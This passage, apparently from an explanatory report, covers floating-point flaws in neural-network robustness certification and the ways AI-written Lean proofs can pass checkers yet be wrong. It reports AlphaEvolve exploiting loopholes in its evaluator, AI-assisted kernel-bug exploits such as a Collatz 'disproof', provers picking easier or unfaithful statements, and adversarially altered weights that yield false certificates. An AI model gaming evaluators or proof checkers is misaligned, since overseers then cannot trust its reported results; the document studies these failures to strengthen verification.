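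In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether that room is enough. The certifier is exact and formally verified, so any failure had to come from rounding in the network. A counterexample was a pair of inputs at most ε apart that the network classified differently in single precision, even though the certifier had approved one of them for changes of up to ε. Murray rechecked every pair in exact arithmetic.

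The first search looked for any counterexample on three ordinarily trained image classifiers, and Murray stopped after collecting 30 for each. But the radii ε were only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, at least 70,000 times smaller than those at which Tobler and colleagues had evaluated the networks. The radii were larger in half precision, which keeps 11 binary digits, ranging from about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³. In double precision they were at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

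Murray then searched for counterexamples at the standard radii, which are 0.3 for handwritten digits (MNIST), 0.25 for clothing (Fashion MNIST) and 0.141 for colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The search started from real test images and considered only changes that a standard image file can store. It found no counterexamples, though it can miss some. There are probably few, because rounding errors can overturn a certificate only if they exceed both the amount by which the image passed the test and the hidden slack in L. In these networks the errors were tiny and most images passed by a wide margin.

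The result was different when Murray assumed that an adversary had chosen the weights. The altered networks contain very large numbers that cancel before the final output. In real arithmetic, this leaves the outputs almost unchanged and L exactly the same. In single precision, the large numbers leave rounding errors, which made the gap between the real and rounded outputs about a million times larger.

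The altered digit classifier was 98.33 percent accurate, compared with 98.40 percent before, and the certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the standard radius. For 24 of those images, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently, so at least 24 certificates were wrong. The same search showed that at least 204 certificates (2.5 percent) were wrong for clothing images and at least 370 (7.9 percent) for colour photographs.

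A certifier that assumes exact real arithmetic can't distinguish the altered networks from the originals, because the quantities it examines are almost identical. For a developer certifying a network trained in the usual way, the old certificates were probably reliable at the standard radii, although the certifier never checked that the rounding errors were small. A customer who receives a network from an untrusted supplier can't assume that its rounding errors are small.

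### A separate bound on the gap

Increasing L would not fix the problem, because Lε shrinks as the two inputs get closer, while rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount no matter how close they are. Murray therefore kept L for the ideal network and added a separate bound on the difference between its output and the program's.

Let m(x) be the lead of the winning class in the ideal network and m̂(x) the lead in the program. Suppose the two differ by at most E₀ at the image x itself, and by at most E₁ at every input within ε of x. Then for any such input x′,

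m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E₁ ≥ m(x) − Lε − E₁ ≥ m̂(x) − E₀ − Lε − E₁.

The argument compares the program with the ideal network at x′, uses L to bound how much the ideal network's output changes between x′ and x, and then compares the ideal network with the program at x. The certifier approves the image only if the last expression is positive for every competing class. For example, if the lead is 0.5 and Lε is 0.45, the old test approves the image with a margin of 0.05. The new test approves it if E₀ and E₁ are both 0.01, but not if they are both 0.03.

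Most of the work lies in calculating E₀ and E₁. *TAO* (2025), which concerns checking the results of floating-point neural networks, gives a standard bound for the error in a sum of n numbers:

error ≤ (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u) × (sum of the absolute values),

where u is the unit roundoff. No number passes through more than n − 1 additions, and each addition changes its contribution by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u. That is true in any order, so the bound covers all of them at once. For 1, 1 and 2⁵³ in double precision, it is very slightly more than 2, and the program that starts from 2⁵³ is wrong by exactly 2.

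Murray uses a similar bound for the products and sums in each layer, then follows the error through the network. If D is the largest possible error after one layer, the largest possible error after the next is

αD + β,

where α is slightly more than the factor by which the layer can stretch its input, and β is the new rounding error. The error before the first layer is zero, because the program receives its input exactly. With α = 2 and β = 10⁻⁶ in every layer, the bound would be 10⁻⁶ after one layer, 3 × 10⁻⁶ after two and about 0.001 after ten. In a real network β also depends on how large the numbers in the layer can become. The certifier has to check that none of them can exceed the largest number in the format, since the error bounds would no longer apply.

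A developer can tighten these bounds before deployment by also running the network in double precision. The difference between the single- and double-precision results, plus a proven bound on the tiny double-precision error, limits the single-precision error at the image itself. The developer can also use the measured sizes of the numbers inside the network to get a smaller E₁ than the worst-case calculation gives.

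### What the bound costs

The new certifier rejected every counterexample from the earlier searches. The table shows the percentage of ordinary inputs in each test set that the certifier approved in single precision. The last two datasets contain handwritten characters, and HIGGS is a particle-physics task.

| Dataset | Ideal network only | With worst-case rounding bound | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
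| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

CIFAR-10 lost far more than the others, mainly because of its inputs rather than the size of its network. The 62-class character network has the same hidden layers and lost only 1.16 percentage points. Each CIFAR-10 colour photograph has 3,072 values, so the input is large compared with the change that the certificate allows. Rounding error grows with the size of the input, while the room that the old test requires grows with the size of the change. On average, the rounding bound was about 1.09 times Lε for CIFAR-10 and 0.08 times Lε for the 62-class network.

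Network size matters too, though less. On HIGGS, widening the hidden layers from 128 to 1,024 neurons raised the loss from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points. With measurements, the loss stayed below 1.4 points.

The certifier first needs an upper limit on how far each layer can stretch its input. Computing these limits takes between a few seconds and a few minutes per network, and certifying each image then takes a few milliseconds on a laptop. For the colour photographs, computing the limits took 19.5 seconds, whereas it had taken many hours with Tobler and colleagues' exact fractions. Murray does the time-consuming multiplications in double precision and adds a proven bound on their rounding error, so the result is still a valid upper limit.

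The method approves no images for the altered networks at the standard radii. It therefore issues no false certificates, but it also rejects images for which the claim may be true. It also approves no images in half precision. For a sum of 3,072 terms in that format, nu is 1.5, so the bound on the rounding error is larger than the terms themselves. This is a serious limitation because specialised AI hardware often uses 16-bit or even 8-bit formats.

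Rocq has checked the theory, but the certifier is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines, and its code has not been proved correct. Murray tested it against Tobler and colleagues' certifier and audited the new parts. Claude Code and ChatGPT helped develop the Rocq proofs, and Murray audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements.

The theorem also depends on a particular description of floating-point arithmetic that common software may not follow. In Murray's tests, the machine-learning framework TensorFlow replaced extremely small single-precision results with zero, which the description doesn't allow. Murray ran the networks with other software and worked out how to enlarge the error bounds to cover TensorFlow's behaviour, though Rocq has not checked that extension. The theory doesn't cover operations that hardware combines into one step, or activation functions such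 as tanh that introduce their own rounding errors.

### The comparison with ERAN

Few verifiers account for rounding in the network. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among those that assume real arithmetic. The main exception is ERAN, from ETH Zürich, which Murray believes is the only other public verifier that can account for rounding in networks of this size. Its graphics-card component, GPUPoly, computes bounds layer by layer and widens them to allow for the program's rounding.

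In double precision, neither tool lost any certificates when rounding was taken into account. In single precision, GPUPoly also runs its analysis in single precision, and its bounds accumulate so much widening that most are useless. To give it a better chance, Murray made a version that does the analysis in double precision and allows for single-precision error only in the multiplications. This version omits part of the error from additions, so its certificates aren't fully sound for single precision, and the comparison favours ERAN.

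The table shows the percentage of test images that each tool certified and the network classified correctly. The last column uses Murray's measurements.

| Dataset | ERAN, ideal network | ERAN, single precision | ERAN, modified | Murray, ideal network | Murray, single precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09 | 90.46 | 96.73 | 95.40 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43 | 0.02 | 17.49 | 79.54 | 79.08 |
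| CIFAR-10 | 41.26 | 0.02 | 3.00 | 35.95 | 27.52 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46 | 0.00 | 52.13 | 75.37 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 71.25 | 70.06 |

ERAN's more detailed analysis certified more of the ideal CIFAR-10 network, but it lost nearly all of that once it allowed for rounding, because it widens the bounds at every product and the widening compounds through the layers. Murray's method keeps the rounding error as a single number and subtracts it at the end. It was also at least 11 times faster per image, though it ran on a laptop and ERAN on a data-centre graphics card.

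These results don't show that Murray's method is better for networks in general. All the networks were trained with a method designed for certification with Lipschitz constants, which suits Murray's approach. ERAN's task was also somewhat easier, because its claim covered a box of changes that lies inside Murray's ball.

GPUPoly's developers say that its certificates hold for any order of addition. Szász and colleagues reject this, while Murray assumes it for the comparison. A simple example supports Szász and colleagues. GPUPoly widens each product by one step of the number format and then adds the products in its own order. Suppose that order puts eight 1s before 2⁵³. Widening lowers 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ − 1 and each 1 by a tiny amount, so the lower bound on the total is 2⁵³ + 6. A program that adds the 1s to 2⁵³ one at a time returns 2⁵³, which is below that bound.

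### Fixing the order of operations

If the program always adds in one known order, a verifier can use interval arithmetic in the same order and precision, and its bounds will then cover the program's results. This is the most direct way to deal with summation order, but it gives up speed and portability. Parallel processors are fast partly because they can split a sum in whatever way suits the hardware, and numerical libraries choose different methods for different processors and matrix sizes. A certificate for one order may stop being valid after a library update or a move to a new graphics card.

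The verifier has to follow the program's order of operations, even if another order would be faster or give tighter bounds. It therefore needs a description of that order, which ONNX files don't contain.

A fixed order also doesn't make the result correct. A program that always computes (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 gets 2⁵³ every time, so its result is repeatable but wrong by 2. An exact verifier that ignores rounding would miss this error.

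### Fixed-point and integer networks

Another option is for the network to use fixed-point numbers instead of floating-point ones. A fixed-point number is a whole number divided by a fixed power of two. With 8 bits, 4 of them for the fraction, the available numbers run from −8 to 7.9375 in steps of 1/16. Adding two of them is exact as long as the result stays in range, so the order of addition no longer matters. Multiplication may still need rounding, but the program can round each product before adding them.

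The range becomes the main concern. Many systems replace a result that is too large with the largest available number. In the 8-bit format, 7 + 7 becomes 7.9375, so (7 + 7) − 7 gives 0.9375, while (7 − 7) + 7 gives 7. A verifier therefore has to either prove that no intermediate total goes out of range or model exactly what happens when one does.

In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) show that verifying networks that use a fixed number of bits is NP-complete if the claim consists of linear inequalities, as it is for ideal networks with rational weights. They explain that an earlier result by Henzinger and colleagues concerned a richer language for stating claims, one that can refer to individual bits. Many readers had taken that result to mean that limited precision makes verification much harder.

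Limited precision neither raises nor lowers the worst-case difficulty of checking ordinary safety claims. But two problems in the same complexity class can differ greatly in how hard they are in practice. Rounding turns the straight segments of a ReLU unit into small steps, so the linear constraints that most verifiers use no longer describe the unit exactly.

Fixed-point networks also tend to be less accurate, and Szász notes that converting a trained network to lower precision often causes a considerable loss. The converted network is a different function from the original, so it needs its own proof.

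### Verifying the floating-point code

The remaining approach is to treat the deployed network as an ordinary program and verify its code, rounding included. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why this matters with SoftSign, an activation function that computes x/(|x| + 1). In real arithmetic, a larger input always gives a larger output. In single precision, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.93749994. A proof that relies on SoftSign never decreasing would therefore be wrong for the program, even though it would be correct for the network in real arithmetic.

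One study tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 claims about C programs that ranged from single activation functions to neural networks with 170,000 parameters. For most of these programs, the researchers knew in advance which claims were true, either by construction or from testing every possible input. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per claim. On average, the verifiers gave a correct answer for 11 percent of the claims, a wrong answer for 3 percent and no answer for the rest.

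| Verifier | Correct answers | False alarms | False "safe" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the wrong answers were false alarms, which waste time but don't certify anything unsafe. PeSCo is the exception, because 10 of its 34 "safe" verdicts were false. Modelling the arithmetic bit by bit therefore doesn't make a verifier trustworthy if its own code has bugs.

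Some false alarms came from standard mathematical functions such as the exponential, whose results the C language doesn't specify exactly. When Manino and colleagues added the source code of these functions to the programs, CBMC and Pinaka gave far fewer wrong answers. Other tools gave more wrong answers, and some solved fewer problems because they had more code to analyse.

The tools also did poorly on larger problems. On average, they solved 42 percent of the claims about single layers but less than 10 percent in every category of complete networks. The largest group was 296 claims about small control networks, for tasks such as balancing a pole and docking a spacecraft. CBMC solved 80 of these, and the other tools solved none.

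ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help develop, has improved unevenly. Its 2023 version gave 295 wrong answers because of a bug in an unrelated part of the program. Nobody noticed the bug until the group released an earlier set of these tests. The 2024 version gave no wrong answers. The 2025 version solved 231 claims but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved 114 with no errors.

An ideal network can also violate a property on inputs for which the real program satisfies it. Some of the claims came from the yearly verifier competition, where tools had found counterexamples to 208 of them. For two of these claims, none of the reported counterexamples broke the property when the network ran as C code. Manino and colleagues removed both claims from the tests because the C program might still be unsafe for some other input.

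A proof about C code still relies on the compiler and processor to carry out the arithmetic as written. That is easier to ensure on a microcontroller running one small program than on a graphics card with several layers of optimised libraries. The networks that software verifiers can currently handle are small enough to run on a microcontroller.

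## Can an AI-written proof pass a checker and still be wrong?

An AI-written proof can pass a checker and still be wrong in three ways. The test may check too little, the checker may have a bug, or the proof may be correct but prove something other than what people think it proves. Better software can address the first two problems, but someone still has to read the statement being proved and decide whether it is the right one.

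### Conditions tested only at sample points

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for mathematical objects with a desired property, such as dense packings of shapes. A language model writes programs, an evaluator (usually supplied by the user) scores them, and the language model then writes variations on the best ones. In its usual mode, each program itself searches for objects, so one call to the language model can lead to millions of candidates.

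In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known answer to most of them and improved on several. But they observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the evaluator instead of finding real solutions. Some loopholes arose because the evaluator tested conditions such as positivity only at a finite set of points, although they must hold everywhere.

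A toy problem shows how this can happen. Suppose the task is to find a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that is never negative and has the lowest possible average. The right answer is the zero function. Now suppose the evaluator looks only at the points 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

f(x) = −A sin²(10πx)

is zero at all of these points, so it passes. Between them it falls to −A, and its average is −A/2. With A = 100 it scores −50, which no honest answer can match, and a larger A scores better still.

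The same thing could happen with a barrier certificate. If a program tests only a grid of states to see whether B is falling, a search can find a function that falls at every state in the grid but rises somewhere between them.

### Why a search finds the flaws in its test

Suppose a test wrongly accepts one bad candidate in a million. Someone who checks a single candidate can rely on the test. But if a search tries ten million bad candidates, about ten will pass on average. If only one candidate in a billion is valid, the bad candidates that pass will outnumber the valid ones by about 1,000 to 1.

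Ranking the candidates makes this worse. When breaking a condition improves the score, as in the toy problem, the top candidate will probably break it. AlphaEvolve then builds its next programs from the winners, so it produces more candidates with the same flaw. This can happen without any intention to cheat. Ordinary optimization solvers do something similar on a smaller scale, because they push an answer to the edge of what the constraints allow, and so into the tolerance.

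More sample points don't solve the problem. If the evaluator doubles their number, sin²(20πx) is zero at all of them. Picking new points at random after the search ends is better, because no candidate can be fitted to them, but a narrow dip can still fall between them.

A rigorous test has to cover the gaps between sample points. If the samples are h apart, every point is within h/2 of one. If the slope of f is also never steeper than L, f can drop by at most Lh/2 from its value at the nearest sample. So if f is at least Lh/2 at every sample, it can't be negative anywhere. The toy function fails this test. Its slope reaches 10πA, so with h = 0.1 it would have to be at least 1.57A at every sample, but it is zero at all of them. Interval arithmetic also covers the gaps, by bounding the function over whole pieces of the interval.

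The other remedy is to prove the result separately after the search. One problem concerned sets in a finite three-dimensional space that contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a construction, and a second AI system, Deep Think, derived a proof. A third, AlphaProof, then translated that proof into Lean. In four dimensions the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians had to check it by hand.

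### What Lean's kernel is supposed to guarantee

A Lean file contains definitions, a statement and instructions for building a proof. A large component called the elaborator turns these into a fully detailed proof for the kernel to check.

Lean also supports metaprograms, which run while Lean processes a file and can change how it interprets the rest. Mathematicians use them for notation and automation, but an AI-written file can contain them too. Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the malicious group.

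For those, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. The user writes the intended statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator builds the AI's proof in a sandbox, where code can't affect the rest of the computer, and exports the finished proof as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the kernel accepts the proof and that the proved statement matches the trusted one.

A kernel bug matters most when it allows a proof of False, a statement that should have no proof. In Lean's logic, every statement follows from False, so anyone who can make the kernel accept a proof of False can make it accept a proof of any claim, including that an unsafe controller is safe.

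Lean's logic itself is unlikely to contain a contradiction. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate a version of the type theory behind Lean into ordinary set theory with some extra axioms, so a contradiction in one would produce a contradiction in the other. But the kernel, which checks the proofs, is a program, and in 2026 it turned out to contain several bugs.

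### The Collatz "disproof" and other kernel bugs

On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could use the bug to get any theorem accepted. According to Lean's release notes (2026), such a program already had more direct ways to do this, and the bug didn't affect comparator.

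On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that we always reach 1 if we start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Kumar's file contained no "sorry", the keyword that marks an unfinished proof in Lean, and the official kernel accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False and reported the bug. The developers posted a fix within an hour.

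Lean users can define new types of object, and the kernel has to check that each definition makes sense. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) explains that in one kind of nested definition, certain arguments dropped out before the kernel had checked them, so it could accept a definition with a meaningless argument. Lean's elaborator does check these arguments, so only a metaprogram that sent the definition directly to the kernel could trigger the bug. An honest author was very unlikely to trigger it by accident.

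The "disproof" also passed a second kernel, a week-old copy of nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in the programming language Rust. Nanoda checks the arguments that the official kernel skipped, so it should have caught the mistake, but the old copy had an unrelated bug. It failed to verify a name in another part of the proof, and the file put something there that the old copy accepted and the official kernel never inspected. Jeremy Chen had already reported the bug, and the current version no longer had it.

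This shows the limits of independent checkers. If two kernels each miss one bad proof in a million, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same one about once in a trillion. That estimate applies only to accidental errors, because someone who can test proofs against both kernels can look for one that exploits a different bug in each, and an AI search can do this quickly. Kumar thought the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested instead that models strong enough to find such bugs had only just become available.

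The case also shows why checkers shouldn't share code or design. Lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because it reused that kernel's treatment of these definitions. Similarly, two neural network verifiers certified the same false claims because both relied on the auto_LiRPA library.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in the official kernel. It found several. Nanoda caught them all, and Lean's developers fixed them. The search continued into August, when de Moura published a second postmortem. Tristan Stérin has used AI to search for proofs of False in both Lean and Rocq.

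### Bugs outside the kernel

*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes another false proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked as checked. Anthropic had just announced a genuine formal proof of the theorem, 13 million lines long. The false proof was tiny and exploited a bug in a low-level function that extracts part of a text string. Ilunga's team found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review. The kernel was not at fault, but a reader who looked only at Lean's check marks would have had no reason to doubt the proof.

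A program verified in Lean can have similar problems. *Who watches the watchers* reports two bugs that a testing tool found by feeding malformed files to lean-zip, a verified compression library. Both were in code that the proofs did not cover. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. The other was in the library's archive reader, which accepted a size from the file without validating it.

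Numerical safety proofs may depend on code outside the kernel because checking a large certificate step by step in the kernel can be slow. Lean therefore also lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code. According to an earlier version of Lean's manual, this adds the compiler to the trusted base, along with any fast replacement code that a library uses in place of its formal definitions. If the compiled code and the definition disagree, the kernel can accept a false claim. The manual also warns that comparator can't check such proofs, because it has no access to the compiler.

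### Kernels with a proof of their own

In October, Lean's developers released a command that rechecks a whole project in a sandbox. Its strictest mode runs four kernels in addition to the official one, and repeats the official check with extra protection against corrupted memory. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of the new kernels, con-leche, as the first for Lean that is both written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

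"Consistent" here means that the definitions and theorems in any collection con-leche accepts are all true together in some structure in set theory. False is never true in such a structure, so con-leche can't accept False as a theorem. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel's checking algorithm, such as the one behind the Collatz "disproof". The proof doesn't slow the kernel down. Con-leche checks Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds on eight threads, and executes about 31 percent fewer instructions than the official kernel.

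The consistency proof assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. A more practical concern is that the official kernel, which checked the proof, had several known bugs only months earlier. A bug in the kernel would matter only if the proof happened to rely on it, and rechecking the proof with an independent kernel would make that less likely.

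Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, which could have bugs. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two kernels use different compilers and runtimes, so a bug in one compiler is unlikely to affect both.

Developers can also test kernels directly. The Lean Kernel Arena runs each kernel on invalid proofs that it should reject and valid ones that it should accept. It ranks kernels first by how few invalid proofs they accept, and now includes tests based on the Collatz bug. Like SoundnessBench for neural network verifiers, the arena can reveal a mistake but can't show that none remain.

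For now, the largest AI-written proofs are the hardest to recheck. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million lines, and the code for another recent theorem has more than 50 million, compared with 2.5 million in Mathlib. De Moura says the current method of running external kernels doesn't scale to projects of that size. Lean's developers are working on a more compact format and on ways to recheck only what has changed.

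### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel establishes only that a proof matches its formal statement. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, lists four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026): whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it uses only the accepted axioms, and whether a second kernel also accepts it.

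Buzzard gives an example of a subtle mismatch. A natural way to write Fermat's Last Theorem is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, though nobody could prove it.

People would notice that mistake when every attempt at a proof failed. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 5 is 0. Suppose a specification defines the distance d to a wall, in metres, as a natural number and requires d − 5 ≥ 0, to keep the vehicle at least 5 metres away. Lean can prove this inequality for every d, including d = 2.

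*FaithSieve* (2026) lists other ways in which an AI translation can change a claim, among them added conditions, altered quantifiers and weaker conclusions. Suppose the intended claim is that every path starting within 3/5 of the origin stays out of an unsafe region forever. The following statements might look similar in a long file:

- Every path that starts within 3/5 of the origin and more than 1 from it stays out of the region forever.
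- Some path that starts within 3/5 of the origin stays out of the region forever.
- Every path that starts within 3/5 of the origin is outside the region at time zero.

No path meets the first statement's conditions, so it is true of every system. The other two can be true of an unsafe system. A prover that chooses the statement and is rewarded only for finished proofs will tend to produce statements like these.

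There is some evidence of this kind of selection in simpler tasks. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) studied AI systems that translate mathematical statements into Lean. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two language models from different families both judged that it meant the same as the original. This test agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 91.5 percent of cases. When an AI agent could see Lean's error messages, many more of its translations compiled, but nearly half of that gain failed the test of meaning. The test sometimes rejects faithful translations, so the share that was actually unfaithful may be somewhat lower.

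### OpenAI's theorems and the finite simple groups

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who sees a paper alongside Lean code could assume that it does.

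Checking whether the statements match can take a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file containing the statement depends on more than 250,000 lines of Lean code in an AI-generated library, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that give the theorem its meaning. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the list.

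Buzzard considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If someone had defined one of the groups wrongly, the list would probably be missing a group and the theorem would be false, so nobody could prove it. A proof is weaker evidence that a safety claim is stated correctly. In the earlier example, typing 0.34 instead of 0.33 as the danger point makes the claim easier to prove, so a successful proof would not reveal the mistake.

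### When the prose and the formal proof differ

An AI system may produce both a readable proof and a Lean version of it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that the Lean version can be correct when the readable one is wrong. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof claimed that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 and the true value is 1. They asked for the same argument in Lean. The chatbot instead used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. A user who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

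They found similar differences between the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. One step bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper needs m + 4 derivatives of the input, but the Lean version needs m + 5. The difference comes from how the two arguments add up the contributions of waves of different frequencies k. The paper uses a sum whose terms shrink like 1/|k|³, which is fast enough for the sum to converge in two dimensions. The Lean code uses a general-purpose lemma whose terms shrink like 1/|k|⁴, which requires one more derivative. In another step, the Lean bound depends on a quantity that doesn't appear in the paper's version.

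Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the paper's argument is wrong. They say that checking the code doesn't check the prose, so the paper needs the same review as any other.

They also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This rules out a perfect automatic translator for all texts, but a person may still be able to work out what a particular statement means.

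For a safety proof, the final statement usually matters more than the explanation, but people may also rely on intermediate results. Suppose a report says that a barrier function falls at a rate of at least 3/10 on its boundary, while the formal proof shows only that the rate is greater than zero. The system in the proof is safe either way, but an engineer who uses 3/10 to show that the controller can tolerate rounding errors is relying on an unproved number.

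### What each safeguard misses

The table summarises the main ways to check an AI-written proof in Lean.

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the axioms | Unfinished proofs and extra assumptions | Kernel bugs and wrong definitions |
| Rechecking the stored proof | Theorems added without going through the kernel | Tampered files and kernel bugs |
| Comparator | Code that changes the statement or interferes with the checking | Mistakes in the trusted statement, kernel bugs and flaws in the sandbox |
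| Several kernels | A bug in only one of them | Shared bugs, or a proof that exploits a different bug in each |
| A verified kernel | Programming mistakes in the kernel | Bugs in the compiler or runtime |
| Reading the definitions | A statement that means the wrong thing | Whatever the reader overlooks |

Of these, only the last tests whether the statement is the intended one. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* gives a small demonstration with seven files, six of them flawed. Axiom rules caught two of the flawed files, and rechecking caught one that had bypassed the kernel. The other three used misleading definitions, and both kernels accepted them because the proofs were valid.

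A larger audit had a similar result. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a website's audit of its own 26 Lean files using Buzzard's four questions. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean.

That audit also found that eight theorems listed an additional axiom under the new version, although nobody had changed the files. Lean had switched to a different library lemma that uses the axiom. The change was harmless because the axiom is one of Lean's three standard ones, but an automatic check that required exactly the old list would have raised an alarm. Accepting any of the three standard axioms avoids this false alarm.

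An AI system that proves claims about a program shouldn't be able to edit those claims. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a setup in which one AI agent writes the statement and another must prove it without changing it. A tool called Comparator then rejects any proof that is unfinished or uses an axiom not on an approved list. The setup keeps the prover from choosing an easier claim, but the agent that writes the statement can still misunderstand the task. If both agents run on similar models, the prover may be less likely to notice the mistake.

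In that work, Aeneas translates each Rust program into Lean, and the proofs are about the translation. To test whether the translation is accurate, the system runs both versions on the same inputs and compares the results.

### A bet on how long a false proof could last

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between two specialists, Max and Thomas. Max bets that within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result will pass comparator but contain a flaw that takes at least 48 hours to find, even with at least two experienced Lean programmers examining the proof. The Collatz "disproof" wouldn't have counted, because reviewers could see the cheating.

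Max argues that AI companies have a strong incentive to reward models for proofs that Lean accepts, and that this kind of training often produces models that exploit flaws in whatever gives the reward. This would work much like AlphaEvolve's search against a weak evaluator, except that the model itself might learn to look for flaws, and might do so in other tasks too.

Thomas also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts will spot the cheating quickly. Tricks that fool a kernel tend to fail when someone checks the proof another way. For example, if someone writes the faulty definition from the Collatz file back out as ordinary source code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. The code needed to set up such a trick also tends to stand out. Thomas worries more about a small trick hidden in a very large proof, and admits having given little attention to mistakes in the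 trusted statement.

Both recommend treating new definitions with the same suspicion as new axioms. The proof's length then matters much less, since a reader can leave its steps to the kernels and concentrate on the statement. Thomas Hales notes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years, while Anthropic's system wrote its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Nobody can read proofs at that rate, but Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and its definitions come from Mathlib, where experts have already checked them.

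Safety claims often need new definitions, for example of a particular controller and the states it must avoid. Reviewers have to read these definitions themselves, as Murray did for the AI-assisted Rocq proofs about rounding.

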